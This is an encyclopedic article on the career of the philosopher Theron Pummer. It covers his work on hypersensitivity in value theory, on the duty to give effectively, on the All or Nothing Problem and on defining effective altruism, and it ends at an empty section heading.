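# Theron Pummer: career and work in moral philosophy

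## Doctorate in San Diego, fellowship in Oxford and research on value

Theron Pummer is a moral philosopher and a professor at the University of St Andrews in Scotland. Much of Pummer's work is about beneficence, the moral reasons and duties to help others, including how much people must give up to save strangers and whether those who give to charity must give where the money helps most. A second body of work, which began with Pummer's doctoral research, is in value theory, the part of ethics concerned with what makes one life or state of affairs better than another.

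### Background

"Famine, Affluence, and Morality", a 1972 article by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, strongly influenced the modern debate about beneficence. Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that one ought to wade in, even though it would muddy one's clothes. Singer explained this judgment with the general principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. The principle applies regardless of how far away the victim is or how many other people could help. It therefore covers famine relief as well as the pond, and it requires well-off people to keep giving until a further gift would mean sacrificing something comparable to the harm it prevents. A reader who accepts the judgment about the pond can still resist this conclusion by finding a morally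 relevant difference between the nearby child and the distant one, or by explaining the duty to wade in with a less demanding principle.

Effective altruism is the project of using time, money and other resources to help others the most, and the movement built around that project. It shares Singer's concern for distant strangers and adds a focus on cost-effectiveness, which is how much a charity helps with a given amount of money.

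Act consequentialism is the view that one must always do the available act with the best outcome. Non-consequentialists hold that outcomes matter morally but are not all that matters. Most deny, for instance, that one may kill one person to save five. Pummer is a non-consequentialist. In a 2023 interview for *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Pummer gives the example of someone who could save a stranger's life only by losing both legs. The stranger's life is a requiring reason, a consideration that tends to make an act morally required. The loss of the legs is a permitting reason, which Pummer also calls a prerogative, and which can make it permissible not to do what the requiring reasons favour.

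### San Diego and Oxford

Pummer read Singer's article in 2002 and, according to the interview, became convinced of a duty to help people in extreme poverty, then began donating to charities such as Oxfam. In 2010, as a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, Pummer came across Giving What We Can, an organisation that provides cost-effectiveness estimates for measures such as malaria nets and deworming pills. Pummer was struck that the same sum could save one life or instead ten, or even a hundred. In 2011 Pummer took the organisation's pledge to give 10 percent of lifetime earnings to the causes the giver believes will help others most, and at around the same time co-founded a chapter at UC San Diego. Pummer's public talks at its events led to a blog post in December 2014 on where to give, which in turn led to the later work on charity. Pummer told the Blog of the APA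 that effective altruism began as part of private life and only gradually became a professional subject.

Pummer received a doctorate from UC San Diego in 2013 for a dissertation on how to distribute benefits and burdens across people. The university's *Placement History* gives its title as "The Ethics of Distribution" and names Richard Arneson and David Brink as co-chairs. Utilitarian principles favour the greatest total benefit. Prioritarian principles give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and many philosophers find them more plausible. Pummer (2013) raises a problem for prioritarian principles. Suppose Jane is the worst-off person alive, so miserable that her life is worth not living. Someone just as miserable at each moment who lived much longer would be even worse off, and since there is no limit to how long such a life could last, there is no limit to how badly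 off a person could be. Pummer calls people with these extremely long, miserable lives Priority Monsters. If the extra weight keeps growing as people get worse off, we must spare a Monster a mild headache rather than spare Jane many years of misery. Utilitarian principles easily avoid this result, because a year of misery counts the same whoever suffers it. A prioritarian could cap the extra weight, and the dissertation examines views on which priority diminishes, but Pummer concludes that neither prioritarians nor egalitarians can plausibly avoid the problem.

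This partial defence of utilitarian principles is consistent with the non-consequentialism of Pummer's later work, because one can rank outcomes by total benefit and still deny that people must always bring about the best one.

The dissertation's acknowledgements list five mentors. Arneson, Brink and Dana Nelkin were at San Diego. Roger Crisp, who later wrote with Pummer, and Derek Parfit were at Oxford, where Pummer was a Recognized Student in 2011. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) set much of the agenda for Pummer's research on value.

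Pummer's first post was a junior research fellowship at St Anne's College, Oxford, which a profile on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, dates to 2014–2015. During the fellowship Pummer wrote for Practical Ethics, the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre. The biography on the blog lists only the college fellowship, with no appointment at the Centre. *People and charitable causes are importantly different things*, one of Pummer's posts there, imagines a benevolent extraterrestrial who lands on Earth, finds $3 million and, having no ties to anyone, gives nearly all of it to the most cost-effective charities. Human donors do have ties, and Pummer grants, for the sake of argument, that it is not wrong to save one's drowning fiancé instead of ten drowning strangers. But Pummer argues that a favourite cause is importantly different from a person.

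### Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity

Pummer's papers on value repeatedly discuss hypersensitivity, Pummer's term for an extreme difference in value that depends wholly on a slight difference in the facts. Desert would be hypersensitive to conduct if one more mild obscenity were enough to make someone deserve hell instead of heaven. A runner who goes slightly faster may win a great race, but this is not hypersensitivity, because the slight difference in speed causes larger differences that account for the difference in value. Pummer claims that a slight difference cannot by itself make an extreme difference in value.

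The claim matters because of spectrum arguments, a family of puzzles that Parfit was among the first to explore. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, concentrates on a version about pain, which has three premises:

- **Finite Spectrum.** A finite series of pain intensities leads from torture down to the discomfort of a hangnail, and each intensity is only slightly lower than the one before.
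- **Tradeoffs.** For any number of years at one intensity, some much larger number of years at a slightly lower intensity is worse.
- **Transitivity.** If A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

The argument starts with two years of torture. By Tradeoffs, some longer period at the second intensity is worse than that, some still longer period at the third intensity is worse again, and so on down to a hangnail. By Transitivity, some number of years with a hangnail is then worse than two years of torture. If there are a hundred intensities and the duration doubles at each step, for example, the hangnail lasts 2^100 years, or about 10^30. Most people still find the conclusion incredible.

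A natural reply is that some harms are so grave that no amount of a lesser harm outweighs them. On the weaker version of this reply, enough torture is worse than any amount of hangnail pain, and on the stronger version, any amount of torture is. Either way, someone who keeps Transitivity and the finite series must give up Tradeoffs. They must then accept that the series contains two neighbouring intensities between which extra duration cannot make up for a slight drop in intensity.

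Pummer considers two ways of defending such a break and rejects both. One is that additional years of pain add less and less badness, approaching a ceiling. Pummer objects with an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare, in which a fair coin decides your fate. On the first deal, heads means that you die at once and tails means that you suffer for a very long time and then die. On the second deal, heads means that you eat a candy bar before dying, and tails means that you suffer for many times longer. The first deal is surely better if the multiple is large enough. But if badness has a ceiling, then once the initial period of suffering is long enough, no multiple of it is much worse, and the even chance of a candy bar makes the second deal better.

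The other defence is that a slight difference in intensity can offset any difference in duration. Pummer regards this as fanaticism about slight differences, and thinks it helps only a little to say that the longer, milder pain is merely "on a par" with the shorter one, meaning neither better nor worse nor exactly as bad.

The American philosopher Larry Temkin finds Finite Spectrum, Tradeoffs and the denial of the hangnail conclusion all compelling, and takes this to be strong reason to doubt Transitivity, though he is not sure that it should be rejected. Pummer replies with a second argument for the hangnail conclusion that does not use Transitivity. It takes two years of torture as a fixed standard of comparison and starts from the claim that three years of torture is worse. It then adds a principle similar to Tradeoffs, which says that if some period at one intensity is worse than two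 years of torture, then some much longer period at the next intensity down is also worse than two years of torture. Applying this principle at each step of the series leads again to the hangnail conclusion. Pummer thinks anyone who accepts Tradeoffs should accept this principle too, since both are supported by the thought that enough extra duration makes up for a slight drop in intensity. If so, Temkin's three claims are hard to hold together even without Transitivity, and they give at most weak reason to reject it.

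One objection is that the cousin seems plausible only to people who already believe in Transitivity. Pummer replies that it covers only a narrow range of cases, where one pain is slightly milder and much longer than another, and that its appeal there has its own "treat like cases alike" character. This is a fair answer, but Pummer is less persuasive on Temkin's view that how good an outcome is can depend on what we compare it with. Duration could well then outweigh intensity in one comparison but not in another. Pummer points out that Temkin still finds Transitivity plausible, but that leaves open how much of its plausibility remains. Pummer ends the article without choosing which of the three claims to give up.

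### Well-being

In the same year Pummer applied the idea to theories of what makes a life go well. Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad. Pluralists add other goods, such as knowledge, friendship or freedom. In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer (2017) starts from many pluralists' intuition that a life with no pleasure and at least a certain amount of pain cannot be better than some fixed level, no matter how much knowledge and friendship it contains.

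This follows from hedonism, but pluralists have to say what happens to lives with slightly less pain. Suppose that such lives can get better without limit as the other goods increase. Take two lives without pleasure, alike except that one contains exactly the critical amount of pain and the other slightly less. If we give both the same huge increase in knowledge and friendship, the second life can become better than the first by as wide a margin as we like, despite the tiny difference in pain.

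A pluralist can avoid this by capping what the other goods contribute to any life. In Pummer's example, the cap is 1,000 points. Increasing these goods from 5 units to 200 raises their contribution from 300 points to 999, but increasing them from 500 units to 20 million raises it only from 999.99 to 999.999. The cap then creates the opposite problem to hypersensitivity, because a gigantic difference in things that supposedly matter makes almost no difference to the value of the life.

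Some pluralists will reject the intuition about painful lives. Pummer offers them a version that is harder to deny, in which the person is in severe pain at every moment. They may answer that nobody in such a state could acquire much knowledge or friendship. Pummer thinks beings who could do so are at least possible, but concedes that sceptics will need more convincing. The argument would push theories of well-being towards simplicity, and probably towards hedonism, despite the well-known difficulty that hedonism implies a life spent in a perfect simulation is as good as the real life it copies.

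A similar argument applies to hedonism. Many people think that no length of very mild pleasure could be better than a thousand years of ecstasy, and a hedonist who agrees also faces hypersensitivity or a cap. Pummer would give up that intuition because he considers it weaker than the conviction that the duration of pleasure matters. The case for hedonism thus depends on a ranking of intuitions, which pluralists can dispute. Eden Lin, a philosopher who defends pluralism, had already written a reply, then unpublished, that Pummer calls good.

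### Vagueness

In *Sorites on What Matters* (2022), a chapter in a volume on Parfit's legacy, Pummer argues that it is misleading to compare spectrum arguments to the puzzle of the heap, traditionally called the "sorites". Many philosophers suspect that spectrum arguments are just a version of this puzzle. Ten billion grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain is a heap. Something is wrong with that reasoning, and perhaps the same thing is wrong with spectrum arguments. Pummer points out that whether some sand is a heap can consist simply in whether there are enough grains. In a borderline case, "heap" and "not a heap" describe the same situation, and little depends on where we draw the line. But when we compare outcomes, Pummer thinks, "better" and "not better" stand for two different ways for things to be, even if it is unsettled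 which of them obtains.

The chapter's main example is about populations. It starts with ten billion people who have a very high quality of life. A larger population with a slightly lower quality of life seems better, a still larger one with a slightly lower quality seems better again, and the series ends with a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this ending the Repugnant Conclusion. One might block it by claiming that, for a certain number of people at some level in the series, no number of people at the next level down would be better. Suppose Z is that population at the upper level, X is a far larger population at the same level, and Y is as large as X but one slight step lower. X is radically better than Z, yet Y is not better than Z at all, and this is hypersensitivity because X and Y differ only slightly in quality of life. No such result follows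 for sand, because adding vastly more grains to a nearly flat layer does not make it vastly more like a heap.

The derivation assumes that a much larger population with good lives is much better, which many people deny. Pummer suggests that they run the argument with lives full of suffering, where it is harder to deny that more is worse. Another worry is that slight losses to a great many people add up to a large loss. Pummer accepts this, and responds by lowering people's welfare one person at a time, so that at some point a single person's slight loss has to make the radical difference. Saying that the location of the break is indeterminate does not help either, because that would remove the arbitrariness of placing the break at one level instead of another, but not the break itself.

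Since "slight" and "radical" are vague, Pummer also offers a definition without them. It compares two kinds of factual difference, the first no greater than the second. Value is hypersensitive to some degree if a single difference of the first kind changes it at least as much as any number of differences of the second kind could together. In the population case, the first kind is a small drop in one person's quality of life, and the second is the existence of one more person.

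Some philosophers, including Jake Nebel and Teru Thomas, reject an earlier step in the argument, that a finite series of slight drops connects very good lives with barely good ones. If they are right, a great good can outrank any amount of a lesser one without any slight difference having to explain why. Pummer believes that the argument survives if one describes the steps in terms of natural facts, such as the intensity and duration of pleasure, but he does not show this in the chapter, and that is the largest gap in his case.

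### The planned book and the procreation asymmetry

Pummer has planned a book on the whole subject, *Hypersensitive Ethics: Much Ado About Nearly Nothing*, which was under contract with Oxford University Press in 2023. As Pummer described it to the Blog of the APA, the book's thesis is that hypersensitivity in value does not exist. This implies that for any amount of intense pain, some amount of mild pain is worse, so Pummer now accepts the conclusion about hangnails, or something close to it.

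Another consequence concerns the procreation asymmetry, the view that creating a life with more good than bad in it does not make things better, while creating a life with more bad than good does make things worse. On this view, whether adding the same pleasure and pain makes things worse can depend on whether they fall within one life. A new life with 1,000,001 units of pleasure and 1,000,000 units of pain is good on balance, so creating it makes things neither better nor worse. If the same experiences were divided between two new lives, with all the pleasure in one and all the pain in the other, creating the happy life would not make things better, but creating the miserable one would make them worse by a million units.

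The argument here draws on the part of *Reasons and Persons* that first attracted Pummer to these problems in graduate school. Parfit argued for reductionism about personal identity, the view that being the same person over time consists in psychological and physical connections that come in degrees. If that is right, the factual difference between one life and two can be slight, and a slight difference cannot by itself make an extreme difference in value. The asymmetry would then be false.

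Someone who thinks that the boundary between persons is a deep fact will not accept that the difference is slight. A reductionist might also try to save the asymmetry by claiming that the outcome gets gradually worse as the connections weaken. Pummer only outlines the argument and says that indeterminacy complicates it, so the full version is left to the book. The selected publications on the University of St Andrews' *Prof Theron Pummer* page run to July 2025 and do not include the book, which suggests that it had not appeared by then.

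## The move to St Andrews and the argument about where to give, 2015 to 2019

Pummer became a lecturer at St Andrews in 2015. That autumn he also began directing the university's Centre for Ethics, Philosophy and Public Affairs (CEPPA), at first jointly with John Haldane, who had run it for most of the time since 1988. The history on CEPPA's website gives Pummer's term as director as January 2016 to August 2023, when Mara van der Lugt took over. The site's member list now names van der Lugt and Joseph Millum as co-directors. Some outdated profiles, including the one on The Conversation, still list Pummer as director.

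The Centre organises lectures, conferences and reading groups, and has a book series, St Andrews Studies in Philosophy and Public Affairs. In 2016 it launched several research projects in areas where its work might have a high impact, including one on effective altruism. In March 2016 St Andrews hosted a conference called The Philosophical Foundations of Effective Altruism, where the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves gave a keynote lecture. A three-day conference on the ethics of giving followed in May 2017. The programme was broader than Pummer's own interests, and the events he announced on CEPPA's site in 2023 included a panel on climate ethics and a lecture by Sally Haslanger on the politics of care.

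### Whether to give and where to give

Philosophers writing about charity had mostly discussed whether people must give and how much. In *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), Pummer instead asks whether people who may keep their money may also give it to any charity they like. Pummer had raised the question with at least three hundred people, and estimates that about half found it plausible that if donating is optional, so is the choice of charity. Pummer calls the general version of this view Common Assumption: if it is optional whether to help at all, it is optional which helpful act to perform.

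Whether this is true matters a lot because charities differ greatly in cost-effectiveness. In an example that Pummer takes from Toby Ord, $40,000 can pay either to train a guide dog for one blind person in the United States or for surgery that reverses the effects of the eye disease trachoma for two thousand people in Africa.

The article grew out of the December 2014 blog post, in which Pummer imagined one person drowning in West Lake and a hundred drowning in East Lake. You are fifty miles to the south, and travelling to the lakes would cost you $200. Suppose it is permissible to stay where you are. If you do go, you can launch a rescue boat into either lake at almost no further cost, and it then seems that you must save the hundred. Shelly Kagan had earlier used a similar example, in which you need not enter a burning building, but if you do, you must save a trapped child rather than a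 caged bird.

These examples have two stages, but donors don't normally part with their money first and then pick a charity. Pummer therefore moved the traveller to a point midway between the lakes, where $200 would pay for a trip in either direction, and it still seems wrong to go west.

The article's main example, Arm Donor, has the same one-stage structure but involves a much greater sacrifice. One stranger is stuck on track A and a hundred are stuck on track B, with a runaway train heading down each track. You can stop either train by putting your arm on the track, but you will lose the arm, and you cannot reach both tracks in time. Pummer stipulates that losing an arm is a large enough sacrifice that you may refuse to make it, whether it would save one life or a hundred. Saving the hundred is also permissible. But it seems wrong to give up your arm for the one when the same sacrifice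 would have saved a hundred. If that is right, Common Assumption is false, because you may do nothing but may not save the one instead of the hundred.

The loss of the arm is a permitting reason that explains why you may do nothing, but it cannot explain why you may save the one instead of the hundred, since you lose the arm either way. Pummer's general principle, Avoid Gratuitous Worseness, is that it is wrong to perform an act that is much worse than another if the better act would require no greater sacrifice from you and other things are equal. Act consequentialists would agree that you must not save the one, but would also say that you must not stand by. Pummer aims his argument at people who think that standing by is permissible.

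Pummer makes the principle easier to accept in two ways. People who think there is no duty to create happy lives, even when doing so would require no sacrifice and make the world much better, can restrict the principle to acts that fail to benefit existing people significantly or to spare them significant harm. The principle also allows that there may be no single best charity, only an "upper set" of charities that are roughly equal or hard to compare, all of them far better than the rest.

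### Objections to the principle

In *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, a chapter that Pummer read in manuscript, the philosopher Jeff McMahan finds it hard to believe that the only person who has done wrong could be the only one who has done any good. Pummer replies that whether an act is wrong can depend on what else the agent could have done. If you could only save the one or do nothing, saving the one would be permissible. When you could also save the hundred, saving the one means deliberately refusing to do something much better that requires no greater sacrifice. Doing nothing does not involve that refusal. This explains how saving the one can be wrong, but it is still uncomfortable to tell someone who has just lost an arm rescuing a stranger that the bystander acted permissibly.

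Donors might also say that the money is theirs. Pummer answers with a case in which you have a moral right to $1,000 but giving it away would leave you no worse off overall, perhaps because you enjoy helping. Pummer argues that it would be wrong to refuse to save a life with it, so ownership alone does not make helping optional. Pummer also thinks ownership cannot make it permissible to save one stranger instead of a hundred when both options require the same sacrifice from you. Pummer says the same about a supposed bare freedom to do less good than one could.

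Bernard Williams complained that Singer's argument would only make people defensive and less generous. One could similarly worry that Pummer's readers will avoid wrongdoing by giving nothing. Pummer points out that a view can be true even if believing it has bad effects. The effects might also be good on balance, because the best charities do so much more with each dollar that a few donors switching to them could make up for many who stopped giving.

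It is harder to say whether such a donor would be acting wrongly. Pummer offers two answers without choosing between them. The first is that the donor may cancel a gift to a weak charity and keep the money, though doing so for a bad reason may reflect badly on the donor. The second is that the donor may keep the money only for an appropriate reason, such as avoiding the cost of giving. Wanting to avoid giving wrongly would not be enough alone, because the donor could also avoid that by giving to a better charity.

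### From trains to charities

Arm Donor shows at most that Common Assumption has exceptions. Pummer's main claim is that the exceptions are common in charitable giving. Many people may permissibly keep a given sum, because it is large or because they are not well off. Some of the charities they could give to will be equally close to their hearts, for instance because they all fight blindness, but will differ greatly in how much good they do per dollar. It would be wrong for these people to give the money to one of the much less effective blindness charities, even though they may keep it. This argument assumes that differences in how much good charities do on average carry over to the good one can expect from an individual donation, which Pummer acknowledges is debatable.

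The choice between charities is less simple when donors care more about one cause than another. Pummer counts as a cost any loss to a person's well-being, projects, personal concerns or relationships. You may arguably choose a charity that does slightly less good than another if you care much more about its cause. Pummer agrees here with Greaves, who argued in the St Andrews keynote, "Cancer Care and Saving Parrots", that effective altruists should not draw a sharp line between how much to give and where, by saying that people may give less than the best amount but must give only to the best charities.

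This exception could easily leave the rule with few cases to cover. McMahan opens with Leona Helmsley, an American whose estate was worth between $3 billion and $8 billion and went mostly to a trust whose first stated purpose was the care of dogs. For a philanthropist who is fonder of dogs than of people, helping people instead is a greater sacrifice. Avoid Gratuitous Worseness applies only where the better act involves no greater sacrifice, so it does not require this philanthropist to help people.

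Pummer responds by changing Arm Donor slightly, so that saving the hundred gives you a mild sore throat as well as taking your arm. Saving only the one still seems wrong, which suggests a stronger principle that it is wrong to do much less good even when the better act would require a slightly greater sacrifice. Pummer also considers versions for moderate and large extra sacrifices, and thinks they become less plausible as the sacrifice grows. The moderate version seems right to Pummer if the extra sacrifice affects only the donor's projects, but more controversial if it affects the donor's well-being. People who are very badly off, or who have already made very large sacrifices for others, may not have to make even a slight extra sacrifice.

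The blog post had already used the example of a lifeguard to test whether attachment to a cause can justify favouring it. The lifeguard has worked at West Lake for years and is devoted to helping people there, but it seems implausible that this devotion would permit saving one person there instead of a hundred at East Lake. Pummer adds that donors, unlike rescuers, can usually divide what they give, so even a strong attachment may justify giving only part of their money to a favourite cause.

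The argument is therefore strongest for choices between charities with the same aim, where the donor gives up nothing by choosing the better one. Comparing a dog shelter with a malaria charity requires knowing how strong an attachment must be to outweigh a given difference in lives saved. The sore throat and lifeguard examples suggest that attachment cannot easily outweigh a hundredfold difference, but they do not show where the limit lies.

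In April 2017 the philosophy blog PEA Soup hosted a debate on the article, with a critical précis by Johann Frick. Pummer announced the debate on the Centre's site. The Centre also published short commentaries on giving. In one, *Philanthropist Footballers*, Slater discussed the footballer Juan Mata's pledge to give 1 percent to charity. In another, Pummer argued that billionaires who pledge their fortunes must also give effectively.

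### The All or Nothing Problem

Joe Horton had independently reached the same conclusion about charity, and in a 2017 article he pointed out a difficulty for it. Suppose that two children face a deadly threat, and you can either do nothing or sacrifice your arms to save one or both of them. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, and wrong to save only one, because the same sacrifice would save both. Now suppose you dislike one of the children and are not going to save both. Saving neither is still permissible and saving only one is still wrong, so it seems that you ought to save neither. But surely morality should not discourage you from saving a child's life. Horton called this the All or Nothing Problem.

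Horton's solution is that what you may do depends on whether you are willing to make the sacrifice. If you are unwilling to give up your arms, it is permissible to save neither child. If you are willing to give them up for one child, you cannot reasonably use the sacrifice as an excuse, so you ought to save both. If you don't save both, you ought to save one.

In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, Pummer (2019) raises two difficulties for Horton's solution. First, anyone who makes a sacrifice for others must have been willing to make it, so on Horton's view nobody who makes one ever goes beyond the call of duty. Horton accepted this implication. Second, the view is harsher on the willing than on the unwilling. If you are willing to give up your arms and also willing to keep them, and you keep them, it implies that you acted wrongly, while a scrooge who was never willing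 to help did nothing wrong. Pummer considers neither difficulty decisive, but thinks they are good reason to look for another solution.

Pummer looks for the mistake in the step from the two plausible claims to the implausible one. That step relies on the principle that, when one of your three options is wrong and the other two are permissible, you ought to take one of the permissible options if you are not going to take the other. The principle works well in ordinary cases. For example, when your options are saying something nice, saying something nasty and saying nothing, you ought to say nothing if you are not going to say something nice.

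The principle gives a much worse result in a case Pummer calls Hot Death. You can do nothing, press a button that saves a hundred children, or press another that saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Either button will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you will die in agony. It seems permissible to do nothing, but wrong to press the first button, since you could save the child's foot with no further sacrifice. The principle then implies that if you are not going to save the foot, you must let the hundred children die. Pummer finds this absurd and rejects the principle.

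Pressing the first button is wrong only because the second button is better and nothing justifies letting a child lose a foot. It is still far better than doing nothing. Doing nothing leaves a hundred children unsaved, and is permissible only because it spares you a horrible death. Once you have ruled out the second button, you have no moral reason to avoid the first.

Pummer's solution is therefore a conditional permission to save one child or neither if you are not going to save both. More generally, among the options you have not ruled out, you may choose the best one or any that was permissible from the start. If you could save one, two or three children with the same sacrifice, you ought to save all three or none. Once you have ruled out saving three, you may save two or none, and once you have also ruled out saving two, you may save one or none.

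None of this makes it permissible, without qualification, to save only one child. Similarly, someone who is going to commit murder ought to do it gently, but a gentle murder is still wrong. Pummer accepts that "you ought to save both or neither" but rejects the claim that "if you are not going to save both, you ought to save neither", and so has to deny that the two are equivalent.

The permission does not cover every second-best act. Suppose that by giving up both your arms you could save one child's left arm, and could also save another child's life at no further sacrifice. Saving only the arm might be so disrespectful to the other child that it is worse than doing nothing. In that case, if you are not going to save the life, you ought to do nothing. Pummer thinks that saving one of two children is different, because it is still heroic even if it disrespects the child left behind.

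Applied to charity, this means that a donor who gives to a much less effective charity may be acting wrongly, but not that a donor who refuses to consider the better one should keep the money. Some non-consequentialists, including Thomas Sinclair, dispute the premise that it is wrong to do much less good for the same sacrifice. Pummer answers that it would be incredible if doing much less good were wrong when one sacrifices one's arms for nearby strangers but not when one gives money for distant ones. Pummer returns to the problem in the third chapter of a later book, *The Rules of Rescue*.

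### Conditional obligation and the cost of second best

A conditional obligation is a duty that applies if a certain condition holds. The condition can be optional, as with a duty to give effectively if one gives at all, or wrong, as with a duty to murder gently if one murders. In *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation* (2021), Daniel Muñoz, a philosopher at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and Pummer develop a general account of acts that go beyond the call of duty once one has ruled out some other option. They conclude that the 2019 rule demands too much.

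One of their cases comes from Frances Kamm. You have promised to meet a friend for lunch. You may keep the promise, or you may break it to save a stranger's life at the cost of your legs, but you may not break it to sit at home. If you are not going to keep the promise, saving the stranger is the best option left and the only remaining one that was permissible from the start. Under the 2019 rule, skipping lunch would therefore oblige you to give up your legs to save the stranger, which is hard to believe.

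Their own example, Two Buttons, raises the same problem. Pressing button A causes Alice to lose her legs without her consent. Pressing button B does that too, but you also lose your own legs and save Betty, who is in mortal danger. Pressing either button is wrong. The 2019 rule implies that if you are going to press one, you must press B, because it is better. Muñoz and Pummer think this sacrifice is optional, as it would be if Alice were not involved.

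The old rule went wrong because it left out the sacrifice the next best act would require. Muñoz and Pummer replace it with a principle that weighs requiring reasons against justifying reasons, their term for permitting and requiring reasons together. Once you have ruled out an option, a remaining act is permissible if and only if, for every other remaining act, the justifying reasons for choosing the first can outweigh the requiring reasons for choosing the other. Staying at home is worse than saving the stranger, but keeping your legs justifies it. The same reason justifies pressing A instead of B. In Horton's case the principle gives the same result as the 2019 rule, because saving one child is the best act left and the sacrifice justifies saving neither.

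Ruling out an option is different from being unable to take it. Suppose you could wear a costume to a friend's costume party but are not going to. Turning up in ordinary clothes might insult your host, so you ought to stay at home. If you had no costume, turning up in ordinary clothes would not be an insult.

The new principle does not settle the All or Nothing Problem by itself. Some philosophers think that an act's wrongness is a further, decisive requiring reason against it. With that assumption added, the principle again implies that you must save neither child if you are not going to save both. Muñoz and Pummer acknowledge this and regard the flexibility as an advantage, though they find that result implausible. The case against that result still depends on examples such as Hot Death.

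In the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Doing Less Than Best*, Emma Curran (2023) rejects both Horton's and Pummer's arguments for a conditional obligation to do the most good. Curran also argues that costs to the agent can justify doing less than the best in far more situations than people currently believe. Pummer's argument already allows exceptions for costly choices. If Curran is right about costs, more donors than Pummer allows could permissibly give to a less effective charity, even if Pummer is right about Arm Donor, where saving the hundred requires no extra sacrifice.

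## Joint work with Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Roger Crisp

Pummer's argument about charity leaves open whether effective altruists are committed to a duty to give effectively, or to any duty at all. The answer depends on what effective altruism is, a question Pummer took up with Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Pummer and Roger Crisp asked whether people who give for reasons of justice should also look for the most effective way to do it.

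### The volume with Greaves

Greaves was director of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Three years after her keynote at the St Andrews conference, Greaves and Pummer (2019) edited *Effective Altruism: Philosophical Issues* for Oxford University Press. The book was the first collective study of the thinking behind the effective altruism movement. It has a foreword by Peter Singer and fifteen chapters by philosophers, economists, political theorists and researchers at philanthropic organisations.

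Some chapters are about how to choose between causes. Nick Beckstead argues for prioritising the prevention of human extinction and the improvement of civilisation's long-term course, since humanity could survive for a very long time. Amanda Askell argues that funding a promising programme with little evidence behind it can be better than funding a proven one, because we learn whether the promising programme works.

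Other chapters criticize the movement. Iason Gabriel and Brian McElwee think it has underestimated campaigns for political change, and Emma Saunders-Hastings finds something paternalistic in giving poor people bednets instead of cash. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears raise a problem for an assumption in Pummer's own work, that differences between charities in the average good they do also apply to individual donations. If a billionaire's foundation will fill any gap in a top charity's budget, a small donation to that charity may only save the foundation some money.

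MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can and the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote the opening chapter, *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). He defines effective altruism as both the intellectual project of using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and the practical project of using the findings to try to improve the world. He takes doing good to mean promoting well-being, with everyone's counting equally, but treats this as a working assumption that effective altruists could revise.

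The definition does not imply that anyone must take part. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 percent did not want the definition to require sacrifice, and 70 percent did not want it to say anything about what people ought to do. MacAskill also wants people with very different moral views to be able to join, so he leaves out conditional obligations too. One can reasonably think that if helping is optional, helping less than one could is also optional. That view is close to the Common Assumption that Pummer rejects, so a reader can accept the definition and still reject Pummer's main conclusion about charity.

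Both reviewers recommended the book. Balfour (2021), in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, called it the most substantial single contribution to the philosophical discussion of effective altruism so far and praised its willingness to criticise the movement. Berg (2020), in *Utilitas*, was less satisfied with the book's criticism. Berg thought that Gabriel and McElwee criticise how effective altruists pursue their priorities but not the priorities themselves, and that Saunders-Hastings's objection applies to most charity. Berg was also surprised that no chapter is mainly about animals. Berg thanks Pummer for feedback on the review, so it is not wholly independent.

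The reviewers had similar doubts about the definition. Balfour pointed out that Singer derives effective altruism from a duty to help, and that the next chapter, by Toby Ord, argues that donors to global health have a moral duty to consider cost-effectiveness. Berg added that some later chapters seem to concern effective altruism only if it includes a duty. Berg also contrasted the leaders' answers with a 2017 survey of members, in which 56.5 percent thought of effective altruism more as a duty or obligation and 37.7 percent more as an opportunity. But the leaders were saying what the definition should include, while the members were giving their own moral views. Someone can believe in a duty to give effectively and still want a definition that leaves it out, as Pummer does.

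### The encyclopedia entry with MacAskill

In *Effective Altruism* (2020), an entry for the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics*, MacAskill and Pummer adopt nearly the same definition. They think equating effective altruism with utilitarianism is a category mistake, because utilitarianism is a theory of which acts are right and effective altruism is a project. People can take up the project without regarding it as obligatory, and they need not pursue it all the time, just as a fast runner does not always run fast.

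This makes it easy to answer the objection that people are permitted to do less than the most good, because even if they are, that is no reason not to do more. A harder objection is that someone who always tried to do the most good would sometimes have to steal, lie or neglect their family. MacAskill and Pummer first reply that one can limit the project to some parts of life. They admit that a perfect effective altruist would still act wrongly, so they add to the definition that one must not violate moral constraints.

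A further objection is that we have no idea what our acts will lead to in the long run. Deworming a child might, through a long chain of events, bring a genocidal dictator to power in the next century. MacAskill and Pummer answer that going to the movies instead might do so too, and we have no reason to think either act is more likely to, so we should base our decisions on the effects we can foresee. This answer seems right in the dictator case, but it helps less when we have some evidence that a remote effect will occur and cannot tell whether it would be good or bad, as may be true of a health programme's effects on population growth.

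MacAskill and Pummer also consider the worry that tiny chances of enormous benefits will outweigh everything else. Earth could host around 10^16 people over the next billion years. If we multiply lives by probabilities, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion is worth 10,000 lives, which is more than saving a thousand people for certain. They respond that effective altruists disagree about whether to calculate this way, and that working out the answer is part of the project. This response defends the definition, but it does not help a donor who has to choose now.

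There may be no fact about whether the best malaria charity does more good than the best charity for farm animals. Effective altruists would then look for an act that does at least as much good as any other it can be compared with. Effective altruism would have little application if no two acts that benefit different people could be compared, but MacAskill and Pummer find that implausible.

The entry ends with a short positive case based on the claim that we have reason to benefit all others, whatever their race, gender or nationality, and more reason to benefit them more, at least if other things are equal. Most moral theories can accept this claim. MacAskill and Pummer do not say how strong these reasons are or when they amount to a duty.

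### Doing the most good separately and together

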